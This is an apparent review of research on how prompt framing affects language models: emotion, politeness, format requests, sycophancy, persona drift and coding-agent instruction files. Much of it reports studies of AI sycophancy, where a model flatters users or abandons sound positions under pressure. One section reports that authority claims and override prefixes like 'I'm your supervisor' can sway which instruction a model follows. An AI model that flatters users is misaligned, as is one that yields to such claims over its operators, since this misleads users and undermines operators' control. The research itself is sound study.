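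Zhao and colleagues chose six emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. They instructed GPT-4o to write a sentence of five to eight words for each emotion and question, without changing the question's facts or difficulty. For instance, a question about saving money for a holiday might follow "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" or "I feel like crying over this mess." They ran Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 at temperature 0 on six benchmarks, covering arithmetic, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense, social situations and a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks.

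Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On the arithmetic benchmark, GSM8K, the three models started at 94% to 95%, and none of the six emotions changed any model's score by as much as half a percentage point. GPT-OSS, which appears only in this part of the study, lost 1.8 points when the user sounded angry. Putting the emotional sentence in the middle or at the end of the question made little difference.

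Paraphrasing the arithmetic questions lowered scores more. With the surprise paraphrases, all four models lost 6.6 to 7.8 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the less familiar wording, but such similar losses across four models suggest that some paraphrases changed the problems themselves.

The results varied most on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. If a question asks how someone feels or what they will do next, a model might treat a sentence about feelings placed directly before it as part of the story, which would change the question's content as well as its tone.

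Stronger wording made little difference. On medical exam questions, Zhao and colleagues compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other five emotions. At most, accuracy fell slightly, and only in some models. They also asked four graduate students to write emotional sentences for 250 of these questions, in case GPT-4o's were unrealistic. The students were more restrained. For anger, one wrote "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice", where GPT-4o had written "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" Qwen3-14B's accuracy was similar with both sets of sentences, but only 219 questions were usable, too few to detect a difference of a few points.

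### Choosing an emotion for each question

An emotion with no average effect may still help on some questions and hurt on others. Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit this with EmotionRL, a program that reads each question and picks one of the six emotions to put in front of it.

To train the program, they first run the language model on every training question six times, once with each emotion, and record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They convert the six results for a question into weights that add up to 1:

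wₖ = exp(rₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

Here rₖ is the result for emotion k, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the emotions that worked. Zhao and colleagues set τ to 1. They also subtract the question's average result from each r, but this doesn't change the weights. If only the fearful sentence led to a right answer, fear gets a weight of 0.35 and the other emotions get 0.13 each. If all six answers were right, or all six were wrong, each emotion gets one sixth.

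A sentence encoder, which is a model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers, then processes the question. From this list s, a small neural network calculates a probability πₖ for each emotion. Training adjusts the network to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ log πₖ(sᵢ)

The sums run over all training questions i and all six emotions k. L is smallest when the network's probabilities match the weights, so the network learns to favour the emotions that worked on similar questions. Training doesn't change the language model. For a new question, EmotionRL picks the emotion with the highest probability, and the language model answers once.

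EmotionRL matched or beat the average of the six fixed emotions on all five benchmarks that had training questions. Zhao and colleagues also report modest gains over prompts with no emotion. They take this as the clearest evidence that the differences between emotions are more than noise.

However, a selector could beat the average of the six emotions without matching emotions to questions, just by learning to avoid the most harmful emotion on each benchmark. The single emotion that did best on the training questions would be a harder baseline. It would also help to train a selector on six emotionally neutral sentences. Any six wordings will change some answers, so that selector might improve results too, in which case the gains would have little to do with emotion.

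A user couldn't imitate EmotionRL by hand, because it needs thousands of questions with known answers and six runs of the language model on each.

### Emotion and flattery

Emotional wording might affect more than accuracy. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) also measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. They wrote 17 prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, rated from 1 to 10 for intensity, and had GPT-4o mini produce 415 more. The mildest were comparable to "that's a bit annoying" and the strongest to "THIS IS INFURIATING!!!"

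Emotional text had a small effect on factual accuracy. Human-written encouragement gave the best result, raising the score from 0.91 to 0.93, while anger lowered scores by about 0.001. Scores without emotional text ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 across comparisons, a larger difference than any emotion made. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests.

One study measured sycophancy by asking GPT-4o mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without emotional text added to the prompt. GPT-4o mini then judged which of the two responses was more positive. A score of 0.5 means the added text made no difference.

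| Emotion in the prompt | Human-written additions | Model-written additions |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.66 |
| Encouragement | 0.39 to 0.53 | 0.61 to 0.73 |
| Anger | 0.40 to 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Insecurity | 0.37 to 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.27 |

Each range covers the three kinds of work. Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotions make the model more sycophantic. The results for the model-written additions support this, but those for the human-written ones don't, because three of their six scores for joy and encouragement are below 0.5. The largest shift in the table is for insecurity, which made the feedback less positive.

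These shifts in tone are much larger than the shifts in accuracy, but more positive feedback isn't necessarily more sycophantic. A cheerful request may get a cheerful reply with the same criticisms, and the test didn't check whether the praise was deserved. The study also used GPT-4o mini to write most of the prompts, answer them and judge the answers, so the results may reflect that model's tendencies.

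### Polite and rude prompts

Research on politeness is more contradictory. An early study by Yin and colleagues (2024) reported that rude prompts often made answers worse. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported the opposite after testing GPT-4o on 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. Very polite prompts began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and very rude ones with phrases such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

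On a test of 50 questions, a difference of 4 percentage points is two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran each tone ten times and compared the scores with t-tests, which gave a p-value of 0.0 for this difference. But repeating the same 50 questions only shows that the result is stable for those questions. If a rude prefix reliably corrects two answers and changes nothing else, more runs can make the p-value arbitrarily small, but the evidence about other questions is still only two changed answers. Two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. The answer key may also contain errors, because ChatGPT's Deep Research feature produced both the questions and the answers.

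Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, reused those two prefixes on 1,446 questions from six subjects, testing GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They compared the very rude version of each question with the very polite version and with the question alone, making 36 comparisons across the subjects and models. The very rude version did worse in 27, better in 5 and the same in 4.

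This is weak evidence in favour of manners, because the differences were mostly about 1 or 2 points and only three of the 36 were statistically significant, two in philosophy and one in law. Chance alone would produce about two significant results. The 36 comparisons also overlap, because each very rude score appears in two of them. Cai and colleagues calculated their margins of error across questions, which makes their study more informative than the earlier one. They conclude that tone matters little when people ask about a mixture of subjects. Politeness had no clear advantage over neutral wording, and in philosophy GPT-4o mini scored 2.1 points lower with the very polite prefix than with none.

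The team behind the 50-question study has since run a larger one. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, used 570 questions, ten from each of 57 subjects, with seven tones and four models. GPT-4o appears in both studies:

| Tone | GPT-4o, 50 questions | GPT-4o, 570 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 88.5% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 88.7% |
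| Neutral | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 89.0% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 88.2% |

Scores no longer rose steadily with rudeness, and very rude prompts did slightly worse than very polite ones. This wasn't an exact repeat, because the prefixes were new and the models had to show their reasoning instead of giving only a letter. Still, the result gives little reason to think that insults help GPT-4o in general. Of the seven tones, the rude one scored highest with GPT-4o but lowest with both Gemini models in the study.

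Kumar and Dobariya were mainly interested in the length of the answers, since companies that use these models pay for each token of output. Length varied much more than accuracy did. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens after the neutral prefix and 2,195 after the polite one, an increase of 80%. However, the prefixes differed in content as well as tone. The neutral one asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully, and the rude one began "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." Such requests would probably change the length of an answer in any tone. A better test would make the same request for brevity politely and rudely.

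### Politeness in three languages

A phrase that is rude in one language may be ordinary in another, so results from English may not apply to other languages. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) compared English, Hindi and Spanish in *No Universal Courtesy*. For each language, they wrote 100 prompts in each of five styles, and they collected 22,500 responses in total from five models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3. Native or near-native speakers revised the prompts so that the rude ones would sound natural rather than translated from English.

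Their quality score runs from 0 to 1 and averages eight automatic measures, such as grammar, readability and how well one sentence follows from the last. Averaging the published scores over the five models gives these results:

| Style | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly ("Could you please help me understand...") | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but...") | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
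| Plain command ("Explain...") | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Blunt challenge ("Seriously? You don't already know...") | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Condescending ("You probably do not even understand...") | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A different style scored highest in each language. Mehta and colleagues relate this to culture, arguing that Hindi speakers value indirectness and Spanish speakers accept more assertive language. The Spanish result is the most consistent, since the blunt challenge scored highest in all five models. In Hindi, the deferential style scored highest in only two.

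None of the eight measures checks whether a response is true, so a fluent explanation of quantum physics could score well while being wrong. At least two of the tools also suit English better than the other languages, because the readability formula uses constants fitted to English and the grammar checker was trained on English examples. Comparing scores between languages is therefore risky, and the bias may also have affected which style ranked first within Hindi or Spanish.

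The study's headline finding is that polite prompts improve responses by up to 11%, but in its English results the two polite styles scored lowest. The figure seems to come from another part of the experiment, which varied the tone of the earlier conversation. In English, Llama 3 scored 0.639 after a polite conversation, 10.6% higher than the 0.578 it scored after a rude one. All five models did better in English after a polite conversation, but in Spanish three of the five did better after a rude one.

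### Why the politeness studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different models, prefixes and scoring methods. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably due to the number of questions, because a change of tone can have large effects on individual questions that mostly cancel out when averaged over many questions. The best evidence for this is Meincke and colleagues' comparison of "Please" with "I order you", in which GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions shifted by as much as 60 points in both directions.

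The average effects were small, and their direction depended on the model. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions that each model answered correctly in most of its 100 runs. GPT-4o's share was about 4 percentage points higher when it was ordered to answer than when it was asked politely, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.065). GPT-4o mini's share was 6.6 points lower when it was ordered (p = 0.006). Neither model showed a significant difference under the stricter thresholds of at least 90 correct runs or all 100.

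Meincke and colleagues picked the ten largest differences in each direction after seeing the results, and did not correct the p-values for the number of questions. Seventeen of the 20 differences still pass a strict correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by 198, although the very largest are probably somewhat exaggerated. A second set of 100 runs with the same prompt would have shown how much accuracy can shift by chance.

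These differences can help estimate how large an error chance might produce in a politeness study. The tenth-largest difference was 22 points in one direction and 28 in the other. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 15 points per question. The margins of error that Cai and colleagues report for GPT-4o mini imply similar standard deviations, from about 9 to 19 points depending on the subject.

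Suppose that tone has no average effect but shifts individual questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average shift over n questions then has a standard error of 15 / √n:

| Number of questions | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 points |
| 198 | 1.1 points |
| 570 | 0.6 points |
| 1,446 | 0.4 points |

A test with 50 questions would show a difference of 4 points or more by chance about once in 17 attempts, and Dobariya and Kumar compared ten pairs of tones. With 570 questions, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of seven tones about 1.2 points apart. Kumar and Dobariya found the same range for GPT-4o and a smaller one for GPT-5 nano. The two Gemini models had ranges of 2.5 and 3.0 points, which are harder to attribute to chance. Both scored highest with the neutral prefix, the one that asked for a single letter.

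So one team can truthfully report that rudeness helped on its questions, while another reports that it hurt on theirs. A user can't tell from either result whether rudeness will help with the next question.

### Requests about the form of the answer

Two of these studies also tested instructions about answer format, which often changed the results more than tips or politeness did. In one of their prompts, Meincke and colleagues told the models to reply in the form "The correct answer is (insert answer here)". Without this instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 runs fell by 8.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o mini's fell by 12.1. The share that each model got right on most runs hardly changed. The instruction therefore seems to have made the models more consistent without helping them solve more questions.

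Part of that effect could come from marking errors, since a single misread reply spoils a perfect score. The 90% standard allows ten such errors, and the instruction still improved GPT-4o mini's result under it by 10.1 points. GPT-4o's gain was 5.6 points, which was borderline significant.

A different format can lower accuracy. On the classification tasks that Salinas and Morstatter used to test tips, GPT-3.5 did best with no format instruction at all:

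| Requested format | GPT-3.5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.6% |
| Python list | 78.6% |
| JSON | 78.5% |
| YAML | 76.7% |
| XML | 74.4% |
| CSV | 73.2% |

The last five are common formats for data that software can read. The gap between the best and worst rows is 6.4 points, while the five statements about tipping differed by only 0.3. Salinas and Morstatter also ran the JSON prompt with OpenAI's setting that forces the output to be valid JSON. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 73.2%, although the prompt was the same.

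## Effects on priorities, style and persona

Framing rarely changes how many questions a model gets right, but it can change what a model does when the prompt leaves it a choice. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, tested this by giving models two conflicting instructions and adding a short prefix to one of them. They wrote 400 prefixes, averaging eight words, and sorted them into 13 strategies. In some prefixes, the user appeals to a debt ("I've been patient and understanding with you. Please help me now with:"). In others, the user claims a rank, such as system administrator, or claims to be in a crisis.

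### Two instructions that conflict

The 50 pairs of instructions are harmless but contradictory. In one pair, the first instruction asks for a paragraph arguing that remote work clearly improves team productivity, and the second asks for one arguing that it clearly reduces productivity. Both forbid any mention of opposing views. Geng and colleagues put the two instructions in a single message, with the prefix directly before the second. A model could follow only the first, follow only the second, attempt both or do neither. They also ran each pair in reverse order, so that they would not mistake a model's existing bias about remote work for an effect of the prefix.

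The prefix would have almost no effect without conflicting instructions, because models nearly always follow a harmless instruction given on its own. If a model already writes the paragraph 99% of the time, a plea of urgency can raise that rate by at most one percentage point.

Geng and colleagues tested five open models (Kimi-K2, two Qwen3 models and two Mistral models) at temperature 0. A sixth model sorted the replies into the four categories, and its labels matched the researchers' own on all 200 replies they checked. As a control, they replaced the prefix with lorem ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

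| Text before the second instruction | Followed only the second | Followed only the first | Attempted both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 9.0% | 87.2% |
| Meaningless filler | 26.3% | 30.3% | 42.3% |
| Framing prefix (all 13 strategies) | 46.9% | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| Claims of authority and override commands | 55.1% | 21.6% | 21.8% |

Compliance with the second instruction rose by 43 points with framing (first and third rows) and by 22.5 points with filler, so about half of the increase from framing does not depend on the meaning of the added text. Filler mainly stopped the models from attempting both tasks, and on average they then chose the first instruction slightly more often than the second. With a framing prefix, they chose the second about twice as often as the first.

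The models varied widely around these averages. With mock-Latin filler, the Qwen models followed only the second instruction 42% of the time and sometimes used the filler as a heading. Mistral-7B followed only the first instruction 58% of the time. Still, every model followed the second instruction 12 to 28 points more often with a real prefix than with filler.

The most effective strategies were appeals to a debt and claims of rank, which averaged 63% and 62%. Hypothetical framing ("In a theoretical framework, how would you approach:") and claims that other AI systems had managed the task averaged 25% and 26%, no better than filler. The order of the strategies was much the same across the five models, which is unusual in research on prompts.

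Some prefixes change the task as well as framing the request. For example, "Make this the sole focus right now" is an instruction to drop the other instruction. Most prefixes, unlike the filler, also point to the instruction that follows (e.g. "Please help me now with:"), so a plain "Please do the following:" would have been a useful second control. However, even the weakest prefixes point to the instruction, so pointing alone probably has little effect.

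The study can't show how strong these effects are in commercial products. The models ran without a system prompt, and both instructions came from the user, so the results don't show whether a user's framing can outweigh a company's instructions. Geng had noticed in an earlier study that phrases such as "I'm your supervisor" could outweigh them in some models, but that study was not designed to measure this effect. The study also placed the prefix only before the second instruction, because preliminary tests showed much less variation when it came before the first.

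These results give a user with one clear request no reason to claim to be a system administrator. Framing is more likely to matter when a prompt contains conflicting instructions, such as a request for full detail in a pasted template and a request for brevity in the user's custom instructions. Even then, deleting one of the two would be simpler than relying on framing.

### Prompts against flattery

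Many shared prompts are meant to change a model's manner, and prompts against flattery became especially popular in April 2025. Sam Altman had admitted that updates to GPT-4o had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". While OpenAI worked on a fix, TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (2025) shared two prompts from Reddit. One asks ChatGPT to save a memory to "stop commenting on the quality and validity of my questions". The other, "Absolute Mode", is a long list of instructions to omit emojis, filler and closing offers, and to suppress "user satisfaction scores" and similar metrics. Tom's Guide's *I tried the 'Marshmallow Prompt'* recommends a similar "No-Fluff Mode", based on the journalist's own experience.

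A model can easily follow a ban on emojis. But it doesn't use satisfaction scores while it writes, so an instruction to suppress them can at most lead it to adopt a colder tone. The shorter Reddit prompt could even do harm because, taken literally, it forbids the model to comment on whether a question is valid, which users need when their question rests on a mistake.

Removing "Great question!" changes only the tone of an answer. Several recent experiments have tested whether an instruction, usually some version of "don't be sycophantic", can also stop a model from agreeing too readily.

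Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that the instruction reduces sycophancy, but less than changing how the user writes. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as several statements with varying confidence. Two model judges scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. The models showed almost no sycophancy when asked questions and much more when given statements, especially when the user claimed to be convinced.

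They then tested three remedies on the statements. Their statistical model implies that the odds of a higher sycophancy score fell by about 46% when the language model was told not to be sycophantic, 62% when it was told to turn the statement into a question before answering, and 81% when a separate model rewrote the statement. Part of this gain is automatic, since a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The advice is still easy to use, as "Is this plan sound?" is a better prompt than "I'm sure this plan is sound."

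Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured agreement without a model judge. They added a remark to each yes-or-no debate question that leaned towards one answer, and compared how often the model said yes when the remark leaned each way:

S = log₁₀ [ P(yes | user leans yes) / P(yes | user leans no) ]

If the user's opinion makes no difference, S is 0. If the model says yes ten times as often when the user leans towards yes, S is 1. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

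The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" lowered S somewhat in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 but raised it in Llama 4 Scout. It helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when models were most likely to defer to the user. A longer prompt worked much better, with ten worked examples in which the model considers what it would answer if the user leaned the other way. It reduced Claude Opus's S for very confident remarks from 1.40 (about 25 times as many yeses) to 0.02. However, the comparison favours the longer prompt because it let the model write out several steps, while the plain instruction allowed only a single word.

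An instruction can also make a model overcorrect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation*, a 2026 paper on bias and sycophancy, models had to judge between two parties when one of them was the user. The instruction "Don't be sycophantic" barely affected Qwen2.5-7B, which kept siding with the user, but it made GPT-4.1 side against the user. This new bias was about as large as the bias towards the user that remained under other instructions.

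Some tests can't detect this kind of overcorrection. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found that asking nine open models for an independent judgement tended to reduce sycophancy, while asking for reassurance often increased it. One of their datasets contains posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It includes only posts where the forum blamed the poster, so a model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score.

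### Less flattery, colder replies

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measured both sycophancy and coldness over a whole conversation. A language model played a user who sent five messages, pushing back or pressing the same request. In the paper's running example, a team lead frustrated with a colleague who missed a deadline wants a complaint that treats the delay as deliberate. A sycophantic model eventually agrees without new evidence, while a cold one points out that the evidence is missing but ignores the team lead's frustration.

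With an ordinary system prompt, eight current models failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64% of its 390 scenarios. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced the failures in every model, from 64.4% to 7.4% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% in GPT-6 Astra. The substance of the responses changed, with the share of conversations in which a model abandoned a sound position under pressure alone falling from 33% to 5% on average. The judge never found a model that refused to change its view when the user produced good evidence, so the models had not simply become stubborn.

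The accuracy prompt included rules on holding a position under pressure and on matching the strength of conclusions to the evidence. This detail may explain why it worked better than "don't be sycophantic" did in the other experiments, although those experiments used different models and measures.

The same prompt made the models colder. A separate set of 110 scenarios tested whether they acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and left personal decisions to the user. Failures rose in all eight models, and the increase was statistically significant in five:

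| Model | Failures with the ordinary prompt | Failures with the accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a balanced prompt that kept the rules about evidence and pressure but asked for proportionate warmth. In the four models they tried, it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, and no model failed more than 2 of the 110 scenarios on warmth. The accuracy prompt still produced the least sycophancy. They tuned the balanced prompt against their own scoring rules, so it would probably work less well elsewhere.

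The failure rates are also higher than an ordinary user would see, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that had already made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the rates, since they tested every prompt on the same scenarios and the sycophancy rates changed by only 3 to 5 points between repeat runs.

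Under the ordinary prompt, 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. Someone who evaluates an anti-flattery prompt by the first reply alone has therefore not tested it on later replies, where most of these failures occurred.

Users who want a warmer model face the opposite risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also makes models more sycophantic. But training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does, and the balanced prompt shows that asking for warmth need not make a model more sycophantic, at least when the request comes with rules about evidence.

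### Shorter answers and banned phrases

Length is easier to check than flattery because a program can count words. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) lists wording that helps control length, including an exact word count, a range, an upper limit such as "under 50 words" and a limit of one sentence or paragraph. These give the model a definite target, whereas "be concise" doesn't specify how short the answer should be.

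Specifying a length doesn't guarantee that a model will match it. *LIFEBench* (2025) tested length instructions across tasks and languages and found models generally unreliable, especially when asked for long texts. They often stopped far short of the lengths their developers advertised. The tested models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better, but the result suggests that a request for a short answer is more likely to work than a request for exactly 5,000 words.

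Bans on stock phrases and punctuation have a poor reputation, and OpenAI has admitted that they often failed. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, written for the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo gave the example of a user who told ChatGPT not to use em dashes "and it still did". She promised that custom instructions would work more reliably in the new model, but gave no measurements.

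Style bans, such as a ban on em dashes, are hard to keep because they apply to every sentence. Suppose a model uses an em dash in 20% of its sentences, and an instruction lowers this to 2%. In a 40-sentence answer, the expected number of sentences with a dash falls from 8 to 0.8. If sentences are independent, the chance of at least one dash is still 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A request for a single short paragraph has far fewer chances to fail.

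### How long a persona lasts

Expert personas do little for accuracy, but many people use personas to set a model's manner, such as a blunt editor's or a patient tutor's. Others want an old model back. During the trouble with GPT-4o, one user asked Altman whether ChatGPT could return to its earlier personality, and he replied that OpenAI would eventually need to offer "multiple options". Users can prompt a new model to imitate features of an old one, such as short paragraphs or a teasing tone, but this doesn't restore the old model's weights, so any habits the prompt doesn't describe will come from the new model.

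A persona may also fade as the conversation continues. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and others that models drift from their instructions within as few as eight rounds. One suggested explanation is that the instructions compete with more and more text. A 200-token persona makes up a fifth of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 20,000-token one. The eight-round figure is often cited, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) specifies that it comes from LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, in conversation with itself.

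More recent work shows that the rate of drift depends on the subject and the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had a language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects. The tested models had no system prompt, so the study tracked their default assistant persona, which it measured from their internal activations instead of their text. The persona stayed fairly stable in conversations about coding and writing but drifted much further when the simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI and self-awareness.

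Long coding sessions can make models drift from their usual manner. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined sessions with thousands of steps and found that some models drifted almost at once, some after tens of steps and one hardly at all. Neither the company that made a model nor its level of reasoning predicted how far it would drift. Agents often compress the earlier part of a long session into a summary to save space, but across 169 such compressions the average change in drift was close to zero. A prompt written to restore the assistant's usual manner worked in all 23 models tested.

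*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that personas held better when they stayed in the system prompt than when they remained only in the conversation. The paper made this comparison because some agent programs lose their system prompt when a user resumes an old session. For a chat user, the nearest equivalent to keeping a persona in the system prompt is saving it in custom instructions instead of pasting it into the first message, although the study didn't test that directly.

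Even a lasting persona may make a model's responses worse. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that, at first, models with a persona gave worse responses to general instructions than the same models without one. In long, task-focused conversations the gap closed, but only because the models without a persona got worse.

The accuracy prompt in *FIGS* provides some evidence that current models can keep following an instruction for at least a short conversation. Each conversation had five replies and the judge scored it by the worst one, so the low failure rates mean that the models usually followed the prompt in all five. People who keep one chat open for weeks get many more replies than that.

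### What developers let users change

OpenAI lets users change much about a model's manner. Its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives each rule a level of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from a larger set of defaults. A hard rule prohibits helping a user build a bomb, but the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the user's request outranks the policy against abusive language.

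On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds advice on using memories and earlier conversations to work out what a person wants. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the order of authority basically unchanged. Users can still override many principles explicitly, and even an implied preference can override the weakest defaults. He objected to the removal of lines about kindness, curiosity and love for humanity, which he considers more than matters of style.

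ChatGPT also has settings for traits that people used to request in prompts. GPT-5.1 came with presets such as "candid", "quirky" and "cynical". *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (Çıtak, 2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, headers and lists, each of which can be set to "More", "Less" or "Default". Simo wrote that personalisation should stop short of a model that only tells users what they want to hear. She said that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might be tempted to make him always agree with her, but she didn't think that would be a good idea.

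Changing a model's manner can also change what it is willing to say. iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that the new controls do not affect reasoning or accuracy. That may be true of questions with known answers, where tone usually has little effect on average. It is less certain for advice, because the experiments on sycophancy found that instructions could change both a model's warmth and its readiness to give in. A fair test would be to run the same argumentative conversations with warmth set to "More" and to "Less", and count how often ChatGPT abandoned a sound position.

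## Instruction files and automatically tuned prompts

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on a software project over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. Most projects have automated tests, so researchers can judge a prompt by giving an agent the same task with and without it and checking whether the code passes. The prompts in these trials are mainly instruction files, which hold standing guidance that an agent reads before it works on a project.

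### What the files contain and when agents read them

The two most common instruction files are AGENTS.md, which began with OpenAI's Codex agent, and CLAUDE.md, the file for Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI has since given AGENTS.md to an industry foundation, and many competing agents read it. The format has no required fields. A short example on the AGENTS.md website lists commands for installing, starting and testing the software, followed by a few style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons".

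According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads the project's CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, along with any CLAUDE.md files in the folders above. It reads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when it opens a file there. By default, recent versions read AGENTS.md if they find no CLAUDE.md. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts. The agent starts with only the skill's name and a short description in its context, and loads the rest if the skill appears relevant.

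An instruction file is only text in the context. According to the AGENTS.md website, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence when two files conflict, but Anthropic warns that Claude may choose between contradictory instructions arbitrarily. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file and instructions concrete enough to check, such as "Run npm test before committing" instead of "Test your changes".

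*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) is the largest survey of popular projects, covering 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars. In October 2026, about 26% of them had one of the two files, compared with 60% of the 89 projects with the most stars. The median project's instructions were 818 words long. On average, 53% of the statements were rules, 30% described the project and the rest were references such as commands and links. Only 3.5% of directives were vague, but 74% gave no reason. Language models classified the statements. For 60 statements that Zarzycki also labelled by hand, the two sets of labels matched about 82% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule, but only 43% to 50% of the time on its subject area.

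*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classed 65% of the individual rules in 679 rule files from GitHub as specific to one project, such as where the project stores a password. Only 11% concerned the agent's behaviour or persona. *Beyond the Prompt* (Jiang and Nam, 2025), a study of 401 projects with rules for the code editor Cursor, also separated information about the project from directives to the model.

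### How the files spread

Zarzycki found little word-for-word copying between projects. Only 3.4% of the instruction sets shared a paragraph with files from at least two other owners, and 1% were near-duplicates of someone else's. One set of general guidelines for coding agents appeared in 32 sets. This count would miss borrowed rules that people adapted to their own projects, so actual borrowing is probably higher.

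More of the shared text in instruction files comes from software than from copying. Claude Code's "/init" command examines a project and writes a first draft of its CLAUDE.md, and other agents have similar commands. About 16% of the instruction sets showed signs of such a command, mostly Claude's, which is the easiest to detect because it leaves a fixed opening line. Some programming tools also insert their own paragraphs. Next.js, a framework for building websites, adds a warning that its current version may differ from what the model learned in training.

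Instruction files also come from project templates. *How Vstorm Put AGENTS.md Into Every AI Agent-Ready Project It Ships* (Kozelski, 2026) describes a template that adds both files to every new project. Vstorm reports more than 830,000 downloads of the template, though one project can account for many downloads.

These files also change more than phrases on social media do. Projects later edited 82% of the instruction sets, including those that began as generated drafts, so many files now mix a model's text with people's corrections.

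### Trials with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. It used 300 tasks from well-known Python projects that had no instruction files, and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent tried each task once with no file and once with a file its own model had generated. It also tried the tasks from the lesser-known projects with the developers' file.

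| File and projects | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, well-known projects | −0.5 points | +2.5 | +20% |
| Model-written, lesser-known projects | −2 points | +3.9 | +23% |
| Developer-written, lesser-known projects | +2.4 points | +3.3 | +19% |

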